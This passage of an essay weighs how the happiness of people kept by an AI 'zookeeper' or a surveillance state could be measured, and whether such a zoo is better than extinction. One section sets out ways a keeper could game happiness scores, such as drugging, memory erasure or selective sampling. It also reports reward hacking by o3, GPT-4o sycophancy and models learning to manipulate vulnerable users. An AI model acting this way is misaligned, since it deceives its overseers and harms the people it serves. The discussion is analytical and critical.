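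Kaiser and Lepinteur also found that people's answers led to nearly identical results whether they chose a whole number or any point on a line, which suggests that differences within each answer matter little. They also note that stretching the scale never changes which group has the higher median. If 51% of the free society answered 3, its median would be higher than the zoo's no matter how uneven the steps between answers were. But that median would not reflect the 49% who gave the lowest answer.

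For ordinary surveys, this work mostly answers Bond and Lang. But the participants were free people in two similar countries, so the experiment can't show how people would use the numbers if they had grown up under a keeper or were afraid of what it might do with their answers.

### Asking people who are afraid

Political scientists use list experiments to estimate how many people hold an opinion they might be afraid to admit. Suppose researchers divide a zoo's inhabitants into two groups at random. One group reads three harmless statements and reports only how many of them are true. The other group reads the same three statements plus "I am satisfied here". If the averages are 1.9 and 2.5, the extra statement added 0.6, so about 60% of the inhabitants are satisfied. If 90% say they are satisfied when asked directly, up to 30% of the inhabitants may be pretending.

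Somebody who answers "two" does not reveal which two statements are true. Answering "four" or "zero" does reveal the response to every statement, so researchers try to choose a set of harmless statements that few people would entirely accept or entirely reject.

Researchers used the method in China in June and November 2020, asking around 2,000 people each time about the government both directly and through lists. An online survey in 2018 had also used lists to ask about trust in the government.

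| Statement | Agreed when asked directly | Estimate from lists |
|---|---|---|
| Supports Xi Jinping's leadership (2020) | About 94% | 65–70% |
| The government works for the people (2020) | 90–94% | About 65% |
| China's system of government is best (2020) | 85–89% | Just over 50% |
| Trusts the central government (2018) | 90.4% | 76.7% |
| Trusts the local government (2018) | 72.3% | 67.0% |

When asked directly in the 2020 surveys, most people said they would not protest, and only 8% of those people gave fear as the reason. The lists suggested that fear kept nearly 40% of all respondents from protesting. But even the lists showed majority support for most of what the researchers asked about.

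Estimates of how much people exaggerate their support for the government vary widely. *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* (Robinson and Tannenberg, 2018) estimated 16 to 22 points in China, where a face-to-face survey in 2012–13 had found only 4. *When to Worry About Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) combined 30 years of list experiments, and the paper on the 2020 surveys cites its average for authoritarian governments as 14 points. Some of the difference may reflect growing fear, and some may come from comparing online volunteers with people interviewed in person. Interviewers have sometimes seen the people they interview counting the list items on their fingers.

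People exaggerate their trust in the government for reasons other than fear, possibly including good manners. In the 2018 survey, people who tend to adjust their behaviour to impress others overstated their trust in the central government more than other people did. People who were highly satisfied with their lives also exaggerated, so a false answer about the government doesn't show that someone is miserable.

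A list also gives a less precise estimate than a direct question. If each of the two groups has 1,000 people and the counts have a standard deviation of 0.9, the margin of error is 1.96 × 0.9 × √(2/1000), or about 8 percentage points. Asking the same 2,000 people directly would give a margin of about 1.3 points if 90% said yes. Matching that with lists would take about 36 times as many people. In a zoo of 10,000 people, even a list experiment that included everyone would have a margin of about 3.5 points.

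Longer lists can also produce low estimates when nobody has anything to hide. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023) found in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* that Vladimir Putin appeared 10 to 20 points less popular in lists than in direct questions. But they also tested the method on Fidel Castro, the former Cuban leader, whom Russians presumably felt free to like or dislike. According to their memo for PONARS Eurasia, the list estimate of support for Castro was nine points below the 60% who said directly that they supported him. They concluded that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested. If the zoo's list had the same nine-point error, the suspect share would fall from 30 points to 21.

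*In Search of Self-Censorship* examines how often people decline to answer survey questions. In many authoritarian countries, people skip questions about the government no more often than people in democracies do, which suggests they may not be very afraid. But refusing to answer can attract attention, so a frightened person may find it safer to express approval. People also skipped these questions more often in countries where nobody could run against the ruler in an election, and nobody could in either of Tegmark's scenarios.

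All this evidence is about support for a government. People in China can usually say they are unhappy with their lives without appearing disloyal. In the happiness factory, where happiness is the official goal, saying so would amount to criticising the AI. A list experiment might not help much. The researchers behind the 2020 surveys warn that some respondents may still have worried about online surveillance. The method protects people because the interviewer sees only how many statements they accept, but a superintelligence that watched their faces as they read could probably work out which ones.

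### People who know no other life

People who answer honestly may still use the numbers differently. Cantril's ladder defines the top step as the best life possible for the person answering, so it depends on what they can imagine. Suppose a woman's life scores 40 on some true scale. If she can imagine lives from 0 to 100, she will place herself at 4 out of 10 on the ladder. If she has spent her life in a zoo and can imagine nothing better than 50, she will place herself at 8. Showing her the outside world could halve her rating before her mood or daily life had changed.

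This is different from an adaptive preference, because she may not have stopped wanting anything. She has only rated her life against a narrower range of lives. The error could also make her rating too low. If the worst life she can imagine is a 35, because nobody in the zoo has ever starved, she will place herself a third of the way up the ladder, at about 3, instead of the 4 she would give if she could imagine every kind of life. Captives don't necessarily overrate their lives, so a researcher can't correct their answers by subtracting a few points.

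Bond and Lang found evidence that groups use different standards when they report their happiness. When a survey offers only three answers, nobody can tell whether men are happier than women or just call themselves happy more readily. With four answers, researchers who assume that happiness follows a bell curve, or something close to it, can fix the first two boundaries between answers and estimate where each group places the third. In every case they could test, Bond and Lang rejected the idea that the groups shared the same boundaries.

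Researchers can try to correct for this by asking everyone to rate the same fictional people. Gary King and colleagues (2004) did this when studying political influence in China and Mexico. Chinese respondents rated their say in government higher than Mexican respondents rated theirs, although Mexicans had recently voted out their ruling party. But many of the Chinese respondents also rated their own influence below that of a fictional man who could not vote, thought no official cared about his lack of clean water, and suffered in silence. When the researchers used the fictional people as a common standard, the Mexicans ranked higher.

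This would be a good way to study a human zoo if people inside and outside understood the stories in the same way, but they might not. Somebody who has never made an important decision may read about a woman choosing her career and think only that it sounds tiring.

A survey can also compare people with their own past by asking whether they are more satisfied than they were a year ago and checking their answers against the change in their satisfaction ratings. If people say life has improved but their ratings have stayed the same, their standards have probably risen. This works for adults who remember life before the zoo, but not for those born there, and it fails for everyone if the keeper can alter memories.

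### When the keeper keeps the score

So far, the people measuring happiness have wanted to know how happy people are. A keeper instructed to keep people happy may only want a good score, which can lead it to behave very differently, because any measure of happiness can improve without people becoming happier.

Suppose 80% of a zoo's inhabitants rate their lives at 7 and 20% rate them at 2, for an average of 6. The keeper could raise the average to 7 by asking only the contented people. If an order required it to ask everyone, it could get the same result by letting the unhappy fifth die, unless the order also protected them. It could also drug people shortly before the survey, erase their memories of bad weeks, or teach children that 8 is the polite answer. A keeper that controlled reproduction might breed people who give high ratings.

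Using several measures would make it harder for a keeper to cheat, but perhaps not for long. In free societies, researchers trust happiness ratings more because people who give low ratings also tend to leave their jobs and partners. Such measures normally agree because unhappiness affects all of them. But a keeper can manipulate each one separately, by giving people drugs that lower their stress hormones, training them to give high ratings and preventing them from leaving. The measures would still agree, but their agreement would no longer be evidence that people were happy.

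Tegmark's benevolent dictator avoids this problem only because its designers foresaw the morphine drip, and a superintelligence could probably find other methods they did not foresee.

AI systems already exploit flawed measures. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported several cases in June 2025. In one, OpenAI's model o3 was supposed to write faster code. Instead, it found and returned the answer that the scoring program had already calculated, and interfered with that program's timing. When METR asked o3 whether this kind of behaviour was what the user intended, it answered no ten times out of ten, which shows that a system can correctly report what people want and still do something else.

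Two other cases are closer to the happiness factory because they involve people's approval. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its model GPT-4o flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. The company thought a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others normally. An inspector who interviewed a few dozen people could easily miss manipulation this rare.

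These systems pursued scores that people had given them. OpenAI could withdraw its update within days, but people living under a zookeeper AI could not remove it. The evidence shows that ratings become less trustworthy when training rewards a capable system for raising them, though it doesn't show that a superintelligence would cheat.

### Tests that a keeper could fail

A more convincing test would let people leave. Kaiser and Oswald's research suggests that dissatisfied people tend to leave when they can, and leaving takes more effort than answering a survey question. For example, more than two and a half million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, mostly for West Germany, until the government built the Berlin Wall to stop them.

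For the test to be fair, people would need somewhere reasonable to go, and the keeper could not punish them or their families for leaving. They should also be able to come back, since some might stay only because leaving was permanent. A keeper could choose 1,000 inhabitants by lottery, let them live outside for a year and then ask them where they wanted to live. This would reduce the effect of people's preference for the familiar, which kept half of De Brigard's students in an imaginary simulation even when their life outside would be luxurious. Some people would still return to a zoo they hated because their parents were there, while others might leave a comfortable life out of curiosity. An exit test therefore measures what people want, which is related to happiness but not identical to it.

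Letting people leave would also undermine both scenarios. The zookeeper would have to give up some land or resources and accept that people outside might organise against it. The government in the 1984 scenario controls the whole world, so it would have to create a place it did not control, where people could build the AI it had banned. In either case, people who left might no longer be safe. A keeper could offer a supervised reserve instead, but a choice between two enclosures, like the one the pandas had, would show only which enclosure people preferred.

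If leaving is too dangerous, people could learn about other ways of living and then judge their own. That requires more than removing censorship. When economists gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet, nearly half did not use it, and almost none of the others spent much time reading foreign news. The students began to read it regularly only after the economists had encouraged them for several months, but many then continued on their own, and their views of China changed. People in a zoo might likewise ignore a library about the outside world, and that would not prove they were content.

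An informed comparison also requires information that the keeper can't edit. A superintelligence could fake a convincing film of life outside, or a virtual visit in which everything went wrong. The inhabitants would need their own sources and the freedom to discuss what they found. The world state would have to restore the idea of superintelligence to its history books, along with some of the knowledge it had erased to enforce the ban.

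Independent observers could protect people who were afraid to speak, but only if the keeper did not control the visit. Before Red Cross and Danish officials visited the Theresienstadt ghetto in June 1944, the Nazis deported about 7,500 prisoners to Auschwitz to make the ghetto look less crowded. They painted buildings, planted gardens and rehearsed the inmates. The Red Cross delegate, Maurice Rossel, wrote a favourable report. The Red Cross now asks for access to all detainees, private interviews and repeat visits, so that it can check whether anyone has disappeared or suffered for talking.

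Even these conditions assume that the observers can leave and publish what they saw. In a world state they would have nowhere outside to go, and an all-powerful AI could deceive, threaten or replace anyone it let in. The AI would have to give the observers some real power over it, such as the ability to open the gates or shut down part of its machinery. If they could only write reports that the AI was free to ignore, they might still learn the truth, but the inhabitants would have little reason to risk telling it.

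A superintelligent keeper might not need these tests itself, since it could watch every brain in the zoo. But it would have had to learn what the brain signals meant from people whose reports it could trust. It might have such reports from before the zoo existed, but generations of captivity, drugs or breeding could have changed how the inhabitants' brains worked. To check that its readings were still accurate, it would need at least some people who could say they were miserable without fearing the consequences.

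## Whether a safe but unhappy future is better than the alternatives

Suppose independent observers did get into a human zoo and found its inhabitants safe but miserable. Whether people should have tried to prevent the zoo would still depend on what would have happened instead. A free and happy civilisation would obviously have been better, but extinction, or a free future with a high risk of extinction, might not have been.

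### Catastrophes that leave survivors

Some philosophers group certain kinds of survival with extinction. In 2002 Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" for anything that threatens to wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth, or to permanently and drastically limit its potential. He made a similar point about individuals, saying that a life sentence in prison can be as final as death.

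In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a dystopia from which people can never escape. Ord describes three kinds of dystopia. In an enforced dystopia, a small group imposes the system on everyone else. In an undesired dystopia, hardly anyone wants the system, but people can't coordinate to change it. In a desired dystopia, people mistakenly want a system that is far worse than what they could have had.

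The zookeeper scenario is closest to an enforced dystopia, with an AI rather than a small group enforcing it. The 1984 scenario has no ruler, so it would be an undesired dystopia if most people secretly hated it and a desired one if most were content. The happiness factory might begin as an enforced dystopia and become a desired one once the drugs took effect.

These definitions depend more on permanence than on misery. A cruel surveillance state that fell after two hundred years would not be an existential catastrophe if people could then build something good, but a pleasant zoo that lasted forever probably would be. Whether the zoo is an existential catastrophe also depends on whose potential matters. Bostrom's definition covers all intelligent life from Earth, which could include the zookeeper. If the AI were conscious and went on to fill the galaxy with worthwhile lives, intelligent life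 from Earth would still have a future even though humanity had lost its own.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) discusses whether to define such a catastrophe as a loss of potential or of expected value. Suppose a free civilisation's future is worth 100 and a zoo's is worth 2, but the people in the zoo have a 1% chance of escaping and building the free civilisation. The zoo's expected value is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 100, or about 3, so humanity has lost about 97% of the value it could have expected from a free future. However, its potential has arguably survived, because the best future is still possible.

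Some existential catastrophes are worse than others. With these numbers, extinction loses 100 and a permanent zoo loses 98. Someone who cares mostly about what humanity could have become might see little difference, but the people in the zoo would otherwise be dead or never have been born. A zoo could also be worth less than nothing. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, observes that people traditionally assume extinction is the worst possible outcome, which overlooks the risk of futures full of suffering.

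### A billion people for a million years

The simplest way to compare a zoo with extinction is to add up the welfare of everyone who would live in it. If a billion people live there at any time and the zoo lasts a million years, it contains 10⁹ × 10⁶ = 10¹⁵ years of human life. If the average welfare per year of life is +1, the total is +10¹⁵. If it is −1, the total is −10¹⁵, while extinction adds 0 in either case. A utilitarian who wants the largest total would therefore choose the zoo in the first case and extinction in the second.

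Making the zoo larger or longer-lasting only increases whatever good or harm it does. If people's average welfare is below zero, a keeper that protects them for twice as long does twice as much harm.

Extinction would also cut short the lives of people who already exist. If 8.2 billion people each lost 40 years at a welfare of +5, the loss would be about 1.6 × 10¹², less than 0.2% of the size of the zoo's total, whether that total is positive or negative. This is a strange feature of the method, since most people would consider those deaths the worst thing about extinction.

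### Where zero lies

This comparison depends on what level of welfare counts as zero. Hedonists put it where pleasure and pain balance, and often compare it with dreamless sleep. The lamenter, who enjoys most of her day while grieving over her captivity, would be above zero by that standard. She might be below it if welfare depends on what she thinks of her life as a whole.

Asking whether a person would rather go on living is another way to judge whether her life is worth living, but an unreliable one. People who find life unbearable may stay alive because they fear death or have children to look after, and someone who has had a wonderful life may want to die at the end of it. Philosophers also can't simply ask whether a life is better for someone than never having existed. John Broome argues that it can't be, because if she had never existed, there would have been nobody for whom that was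 worse.

Surveys don't solve the problem, because a scale from 0 to 10 doesn't show where life stops being worth living. In 2018, Tessa Peasgood and colleagues asked a small British sample at what level of satisfaction being dead would be just as good as living. The average answer was about 2, well below the midpoint, which seems the natural threshold if 5 means neither satisfied nor dissatisfied. The table below shows what this means for a zoo whose inhabitants rate their lives at 4.

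| Rating treated as zero | Average welfare per year | Total over 10¹⁵ years of life |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1 | −10¹⁵ |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +2 | +2 × 10¹⁵ |
| 0 | +4 | +4 × 10¹⁵ |

The people, their feelings and their answers are the same in every row, yet extinction is better than the zoo in the first row and worse in the last two. An unhappy life therefore isn't necessarily worse than no life. People who rate their lives at 4 are unhappy by the standards of a rich country, but most of them may still be glad to be alive.

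Philosophers who agree on when a life is worth living may still disagree about whether adding such lives improves the world. Derek Parfit pointed out in 1984 that if it does, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion. A zookeeper scenario in which a vast population lives safe but dull lives seems uncomfortably similar.

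One response is that a new life makes the world better only if its lifetime welfare exceeds some critical level above zero. Suppose the level is 100. A person who lives for 80 years at +1 a year has a lifetime welfare of 80, so each such life makes the world worse by 20. The zoo would contain 1.25 × 10¹³ of these lives, which total −2.5 × 10¹⁴. Extinction would then be better than the zoo, even though everyone in the zoo would have a life worth living. That may be as hard to accept as Parfit's conclusion.

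Jan Narveson held that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about making happy people. Many philosophers share this intuition, and also think it is bad to create miserable people. On this view, miserable future generations would count against the zoo, but happy ones wouldn't count in its favour. If happy lives also can't offset miserable ones, a few miserable people in each generation would make the zoo worse than extinction. The same would be true of almost any free civilisation, so this view gives no particular reason to prefer freedom.

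Most people apparently don't hold either extreme view. In *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), Lucius Caviola and colleagues reported nine experiments with 5,776 participants. Participants thought it was good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones, but they considered a population good overall only if happy people outnumbered unhappy ones. By that standard, a zoo where half the people are happy and the other half are equally unhappy would be worse than an empty one.

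### A risky free future

Whether a zoo is better than freedom depends on the probability of extinction as well as on welfare. Suppose a free future would have an average welfare of 5 if people survived, while a zoo would certainly provide 2 for the same number of people over the same time. If freedom carries a 50% chance of extinction, its expected value is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5, which is better than the zoo. If the chance is 70%, its expected value is 1.5, which is worse.

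In general, freedom is better as long as the chance of extinction is below 1 − *Z*/*F*, where *Z* is the value of the zoo and *F* is the value of a free future in which humanity survives. Here the threshold is 60%. If the zoo has a negative value, freedom is better whatever the risk, because even certain extinction would be better than the zoo.

The threshold depends heavily on how good a free future might be. If people could spread to other stars and *F* were 1,000 instead of 5, the threshold would be 99.8%. Philosophers who expect an enormous, wonderful future usually cite it as a reason to reduce the risk of extinction, but in this comparison it supports accepting a terrible risk to avoid being locked in a zoo.

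Many people would also prefer a guaranteed benefit to a gamble with a somewhat higher average value. One way to represent their caution is to use the square root of each value. The threshold then becomes 1 − √(2/5), or about 37%, so they would choose the zoo over a free future with a 50% chance of extinction.

In practice, nobody can be sure of getting a zoo. People might build a surveillance state, but it could fail. If it had a 30% chance of letting someone build a superintelligence that killed everyone, its value would fall from 2 to 1.4, and the extinction risk below which freedom is the better choice would rise to 72%. A zookeeper AI is an even less safe option, since people would have to build a superintelligence and hope that it decided to keep them. The zookeeper scenario is more plausibly one of the ways a free future could go wrong. If freedom has a 30% chance of leading to a flourishing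 civilisation, a 50% chance of extinction and a 20% chance of a zoo worth −1, its value is 1.3.

The probabilities are also guesses. Yudkowsky thinks that building superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, so this calculation would lead him to prefer even a fairly grim surveillance state to unrestricted development. But he doesn't have to choose between those two, because an international agreement to limit AI chips might remove much of the risk while preserving most freedoms.

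### What survival keeps open

Extinction is irreversible, but people in a miserable zoo may one day get out. Suppose welfare in the zoo is −1 a year, but each year there is a chance *r* that people regain their freedom and welfare rises to +5 a year for the rest of the million years. The expected share of that time spent in the zoo is (1 − *e*^(−*rT*))/(*rT*), where *T* is the million years.

If the yearly chance of release is one in 10,000, people can expect to spend about 1% of the million years in the zoo, and average welfare over the full period is about 4.9. The zoo and extinction are equally good if the yearly chance is about one in 2.7 million. A very small chance of release can therefore outweigh great misery, provided the misery lasts for a tiny part of a long and happy future.

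Lock-in removes this hope of release. If the keeper never ages, changes its mind or loses a war, the yearly chance of release could be so close to zero that the zoo would be worse than extinction after all. Change could also make things worse. A keeper's aims might drift towards cruelty, and people who escaped a surveillance state might soon build an AI that killed them.

If the zoo lasted 10,000 years, about 400 generations would live unhappily so that people in the distant future could be happy. People have often made sacrifices for their descendants, but these generations would have no choice.

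### What the totals leave out

Adding up welfare ignores how people came to be in the zoo. An AI that killed seven billion people and confined the rest would produce almost the same total welfare over a million years as one that admitted a billion volunteers after the others had died of old age. Someone who believes in rights would say that the first AI did a terrible wrong, even if the people it spared had good lives. But rights are also an argument against risky freedom. A company that takes a 50% chance of killing everyone imposes that risk on eight billion people, most of whom have not agreed to it.

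Averages also don't show how welfare is distributed. Everyone in a zoo might have a welfare of +1, or nine-tenths might have +2 and the rest −8. Both zoos average +1, but most people would think the second was worse. The 1984 scenario could easily resemble the second zoo, with a comfortable majority and a few dissenters in prison.

Finally, the totals include only humans. People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, so an AI that ended animal farming might spare animals far more suffering than it caused people. If it covered the Earth with machines, it would also kill wild animals. The AI's own civilisation might contain conscious minds too. If a trillion of them lived at +1 for every billion people at −1, the human misery would reduce the total by only 0.1%. A utilitarian might then prefer that civilisation to a free human one, especially if free humans would have enslaved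 conscious AIs.

### A kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom explains why having a keeper might be wrong in itself, even in a zoo with excellent welfare. In his view, one person dominates another by having the power to interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Power is arbitrary when nothing forces its holder to respect the interests of the people it affects, as they understand those interests. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, repeats Pettit's example of a horse that isn't free even when its rider lets it wander wherever it likes, because the rider still holds the reins. Laws, by contrast, don't necessarily dominate people who can effectively contest them.

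The philosopher Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this theory to superintelligence. Citizens' final protection against a government is their ability to overthrow it, and they couldn't overthrow a superintelligence, even a friendly one that might ask what they wanted and do it. Sparrow doesn't think it would be enough to promise that the AI would never want to hurt people, because it could still hurt them if it did want to. He doubts that anyone could build an AI incapable of acting against human interests, and warns that making its motives permanent would be dangerous if it misunderstood those interests.

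Pettit also proposes an "eyeball test", which free citizens pass if they can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Sparrow expects people to fail this test with a superintelligence. They would try to please the AI, as dogs try to please their owners, and would find it hard to make plans while worrying about its reaction. An accurate measure of their welfare would already include this worry. But Sparrow's main objection is that they would not be free, and that would be true even if they never worried.

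By this standard, the benevolent dictator is no better than the zookeeper. The protector god also dominates people, although they feel free and may doubt that it exists. The surveillance state has no dictator, but its police can interfere with citizens who cannot contest the rules. This is a problem for Sparrow, who thinks people should reconsider researching AI at all if it might lead to superintelligence. If only a totalitarian state could enforce a permanent ban, people would have to accept domination by the state to prevent domination by a superintelligence. They would, however, have a better chance of overthrowing the state.

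A zoo is not necessarily worse than extinction just because the people in it would be dominated, since extinction would prevent domination only by leaving nobody alive. Sparrow accepts that people might in some circumstances be right to agree to become an AI's pets, though he thinks they should see the prospect as a threat rather than a promise.

### Agency as a separate goal

Some AI researchers have reached similar conclusions by asking what an obedient AI would do to the people it obeyed. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that it is not enough for an AI to do what people intend, because it can also change what they intend. An AI that repeatedly recommends actions could narrow the options a person considers, until she chooses only what the AI can easily provide. In their simulations, the AI drastically changed people's values even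 when its influence on them was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences.

They would therefore have AI systems assess their effects on people's long-term agency separately from other goals, and penalise any loss of it. By agency they mean a real ability to predict the results of one's actions and change the world, rather than a feeling of control. An AI that did this would have a reason not to build the happiness factory, even if everyone inside would want to stay.

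The rule doesn't set the size of the penalty. If a plan would raise happiness by 3 units and reduce agency by 2, the AI would go ahead unless it valued each unit of agency at 1.5 or more units of happiness. Mitelut and colleagues also concede that an AI that chose people's goals for them might be safer and better for their well-being than one that did what they intended.

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) argues that no reward could adequately compensate people for losing their autonomy, even to an AI that acted in their best interests. He compares this future to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for an adult who can't make them in their own interests. People could insist on deciding for themselves and get worse results, or defer to the AI and become something like slaves. He recalls that American defenders of slavery claimed slaves were happy. Frederick Douglass,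 who had escaped from slavery, wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy.

Douglass's remark shows how badly the slaveholders misread the evidence. It doesn't establish Krook's claim that captives can never be truly happy, and slavery would have been wrong even if some captives had been happy. Krook's claim about compensation also seems too strong for small losses of autonomy, which people accept when they join an army or enter a hospital. It is more plausible when the loss is total and permanent. Krook also expects people to lose their critical thinking and decision-making skills when they stop using them, so they might be unable to run their own affairs even if the AI later let them.

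### The case for a keeper

Luck grants that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, but argues that this might not be so bad. He says the objection to domination would also apply to God, who could interfere in anyone's life and whom nobody could remove. Anyone who would like a perfectly good God to exist must therefore think some kinds of domination are acceptable. Some people would not like such a God to exist, including the writer Christopher Hitchens, who compared such a God's rule to a celestial North Korea.

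Luck argues mainly through a story in which humanity, living in luxury and frightened, decides to destroy every alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to having one. An AI that can't act against human interests lets this happen, while one that can prevents it. Luck prefers the second AI, even though it dominates people. He thinks people should want to be "optimally" free, meaning as free as possible while still leaving room for someone to stop them when that is the right thing to do. Parents hold a similar power over their children, and the philosopher Anca Gheaus has argued that parents couldn't care for their children properly without it.

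But the AI in the story protects the aliens from people; it doesn't protect people from themselves. Most defenders of liberty already accept interference to prevent murder, so the story might justify a keeper that stopped people from building dangerous AI, but it provides little support for one that confined them for their own good. Parents' power also normally ends when their children grow up. Luck does not claim that adults are like children, and he is not very confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right sort of ruler. Tegmark's zookeeper clearly wouldn't be, since it keeps people as curiosities.

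A paternalist could say that people often choose badly, and that a keeper should stop them from smoking, fighting and driving too fast. The Ohio prisoners whose risk of death halved in prison are an uncomfortable example. But a paternalist claims to know what is good for people, and their misery is evidence that the keeper doesn't know or doesn't care. Paternalism is therefore a much better defence of a happy zoo than of an unhappy one. To defend an unhappy zoo, a paternalist would have to argue that its people would otherwise be dead or even more miserable.

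### What people say they prefer

Tegmark's online survey about his twelve futures is a poor guide to public opinion, because its respondents chose to take part and many had presumably heard of his book. The survey also linked to Conn's summary, which was hardly neutral. It describes the zoo's inhabitants as unhappy, while people in the descendants scenario get "a graceful exit" and feel like proud parents as AIs replace them. Someone who preferred extinction to survival after reading this might have been responding more to the feelings described than to the outcomes.

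More recent surveys have asked Americans about regulation. The Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed 2,000 US adults and found that three-quarters wanted strong regulation of AI, and 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is shown to be safe and controllable, or should never be developed. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* reports an earlier poll by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, and suggests that many respondents may have been thinking of Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. Both institutes favour regulation, which may have influenced their questions.

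These majorities want to avoid the risk, but the questions did not mention what a permanent ban might require. Someone who supports a law against superintelligence may not support making everyone wear a camera around their neck to enforce it. Others doubt that a ban would work. Live Science's *There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle* reports that readers who answered its poll believed it was too late to stop AI, but that belief doesn't show whether they wanted it stopped.

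Psychologists have come closer to testing whether people value survival for its own sake. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked British and American adults to compare a catastrophe that killed 80% of humanity with one that killed everyone. Most did not think extinction was uniquely bad compared with the smaller catastrophe, but most changed their minds when told that the survivors would go on to build a much better world. Nobody seems to have asked a similar sample about a future in which the survivors are kept like zoo animals for a million years.
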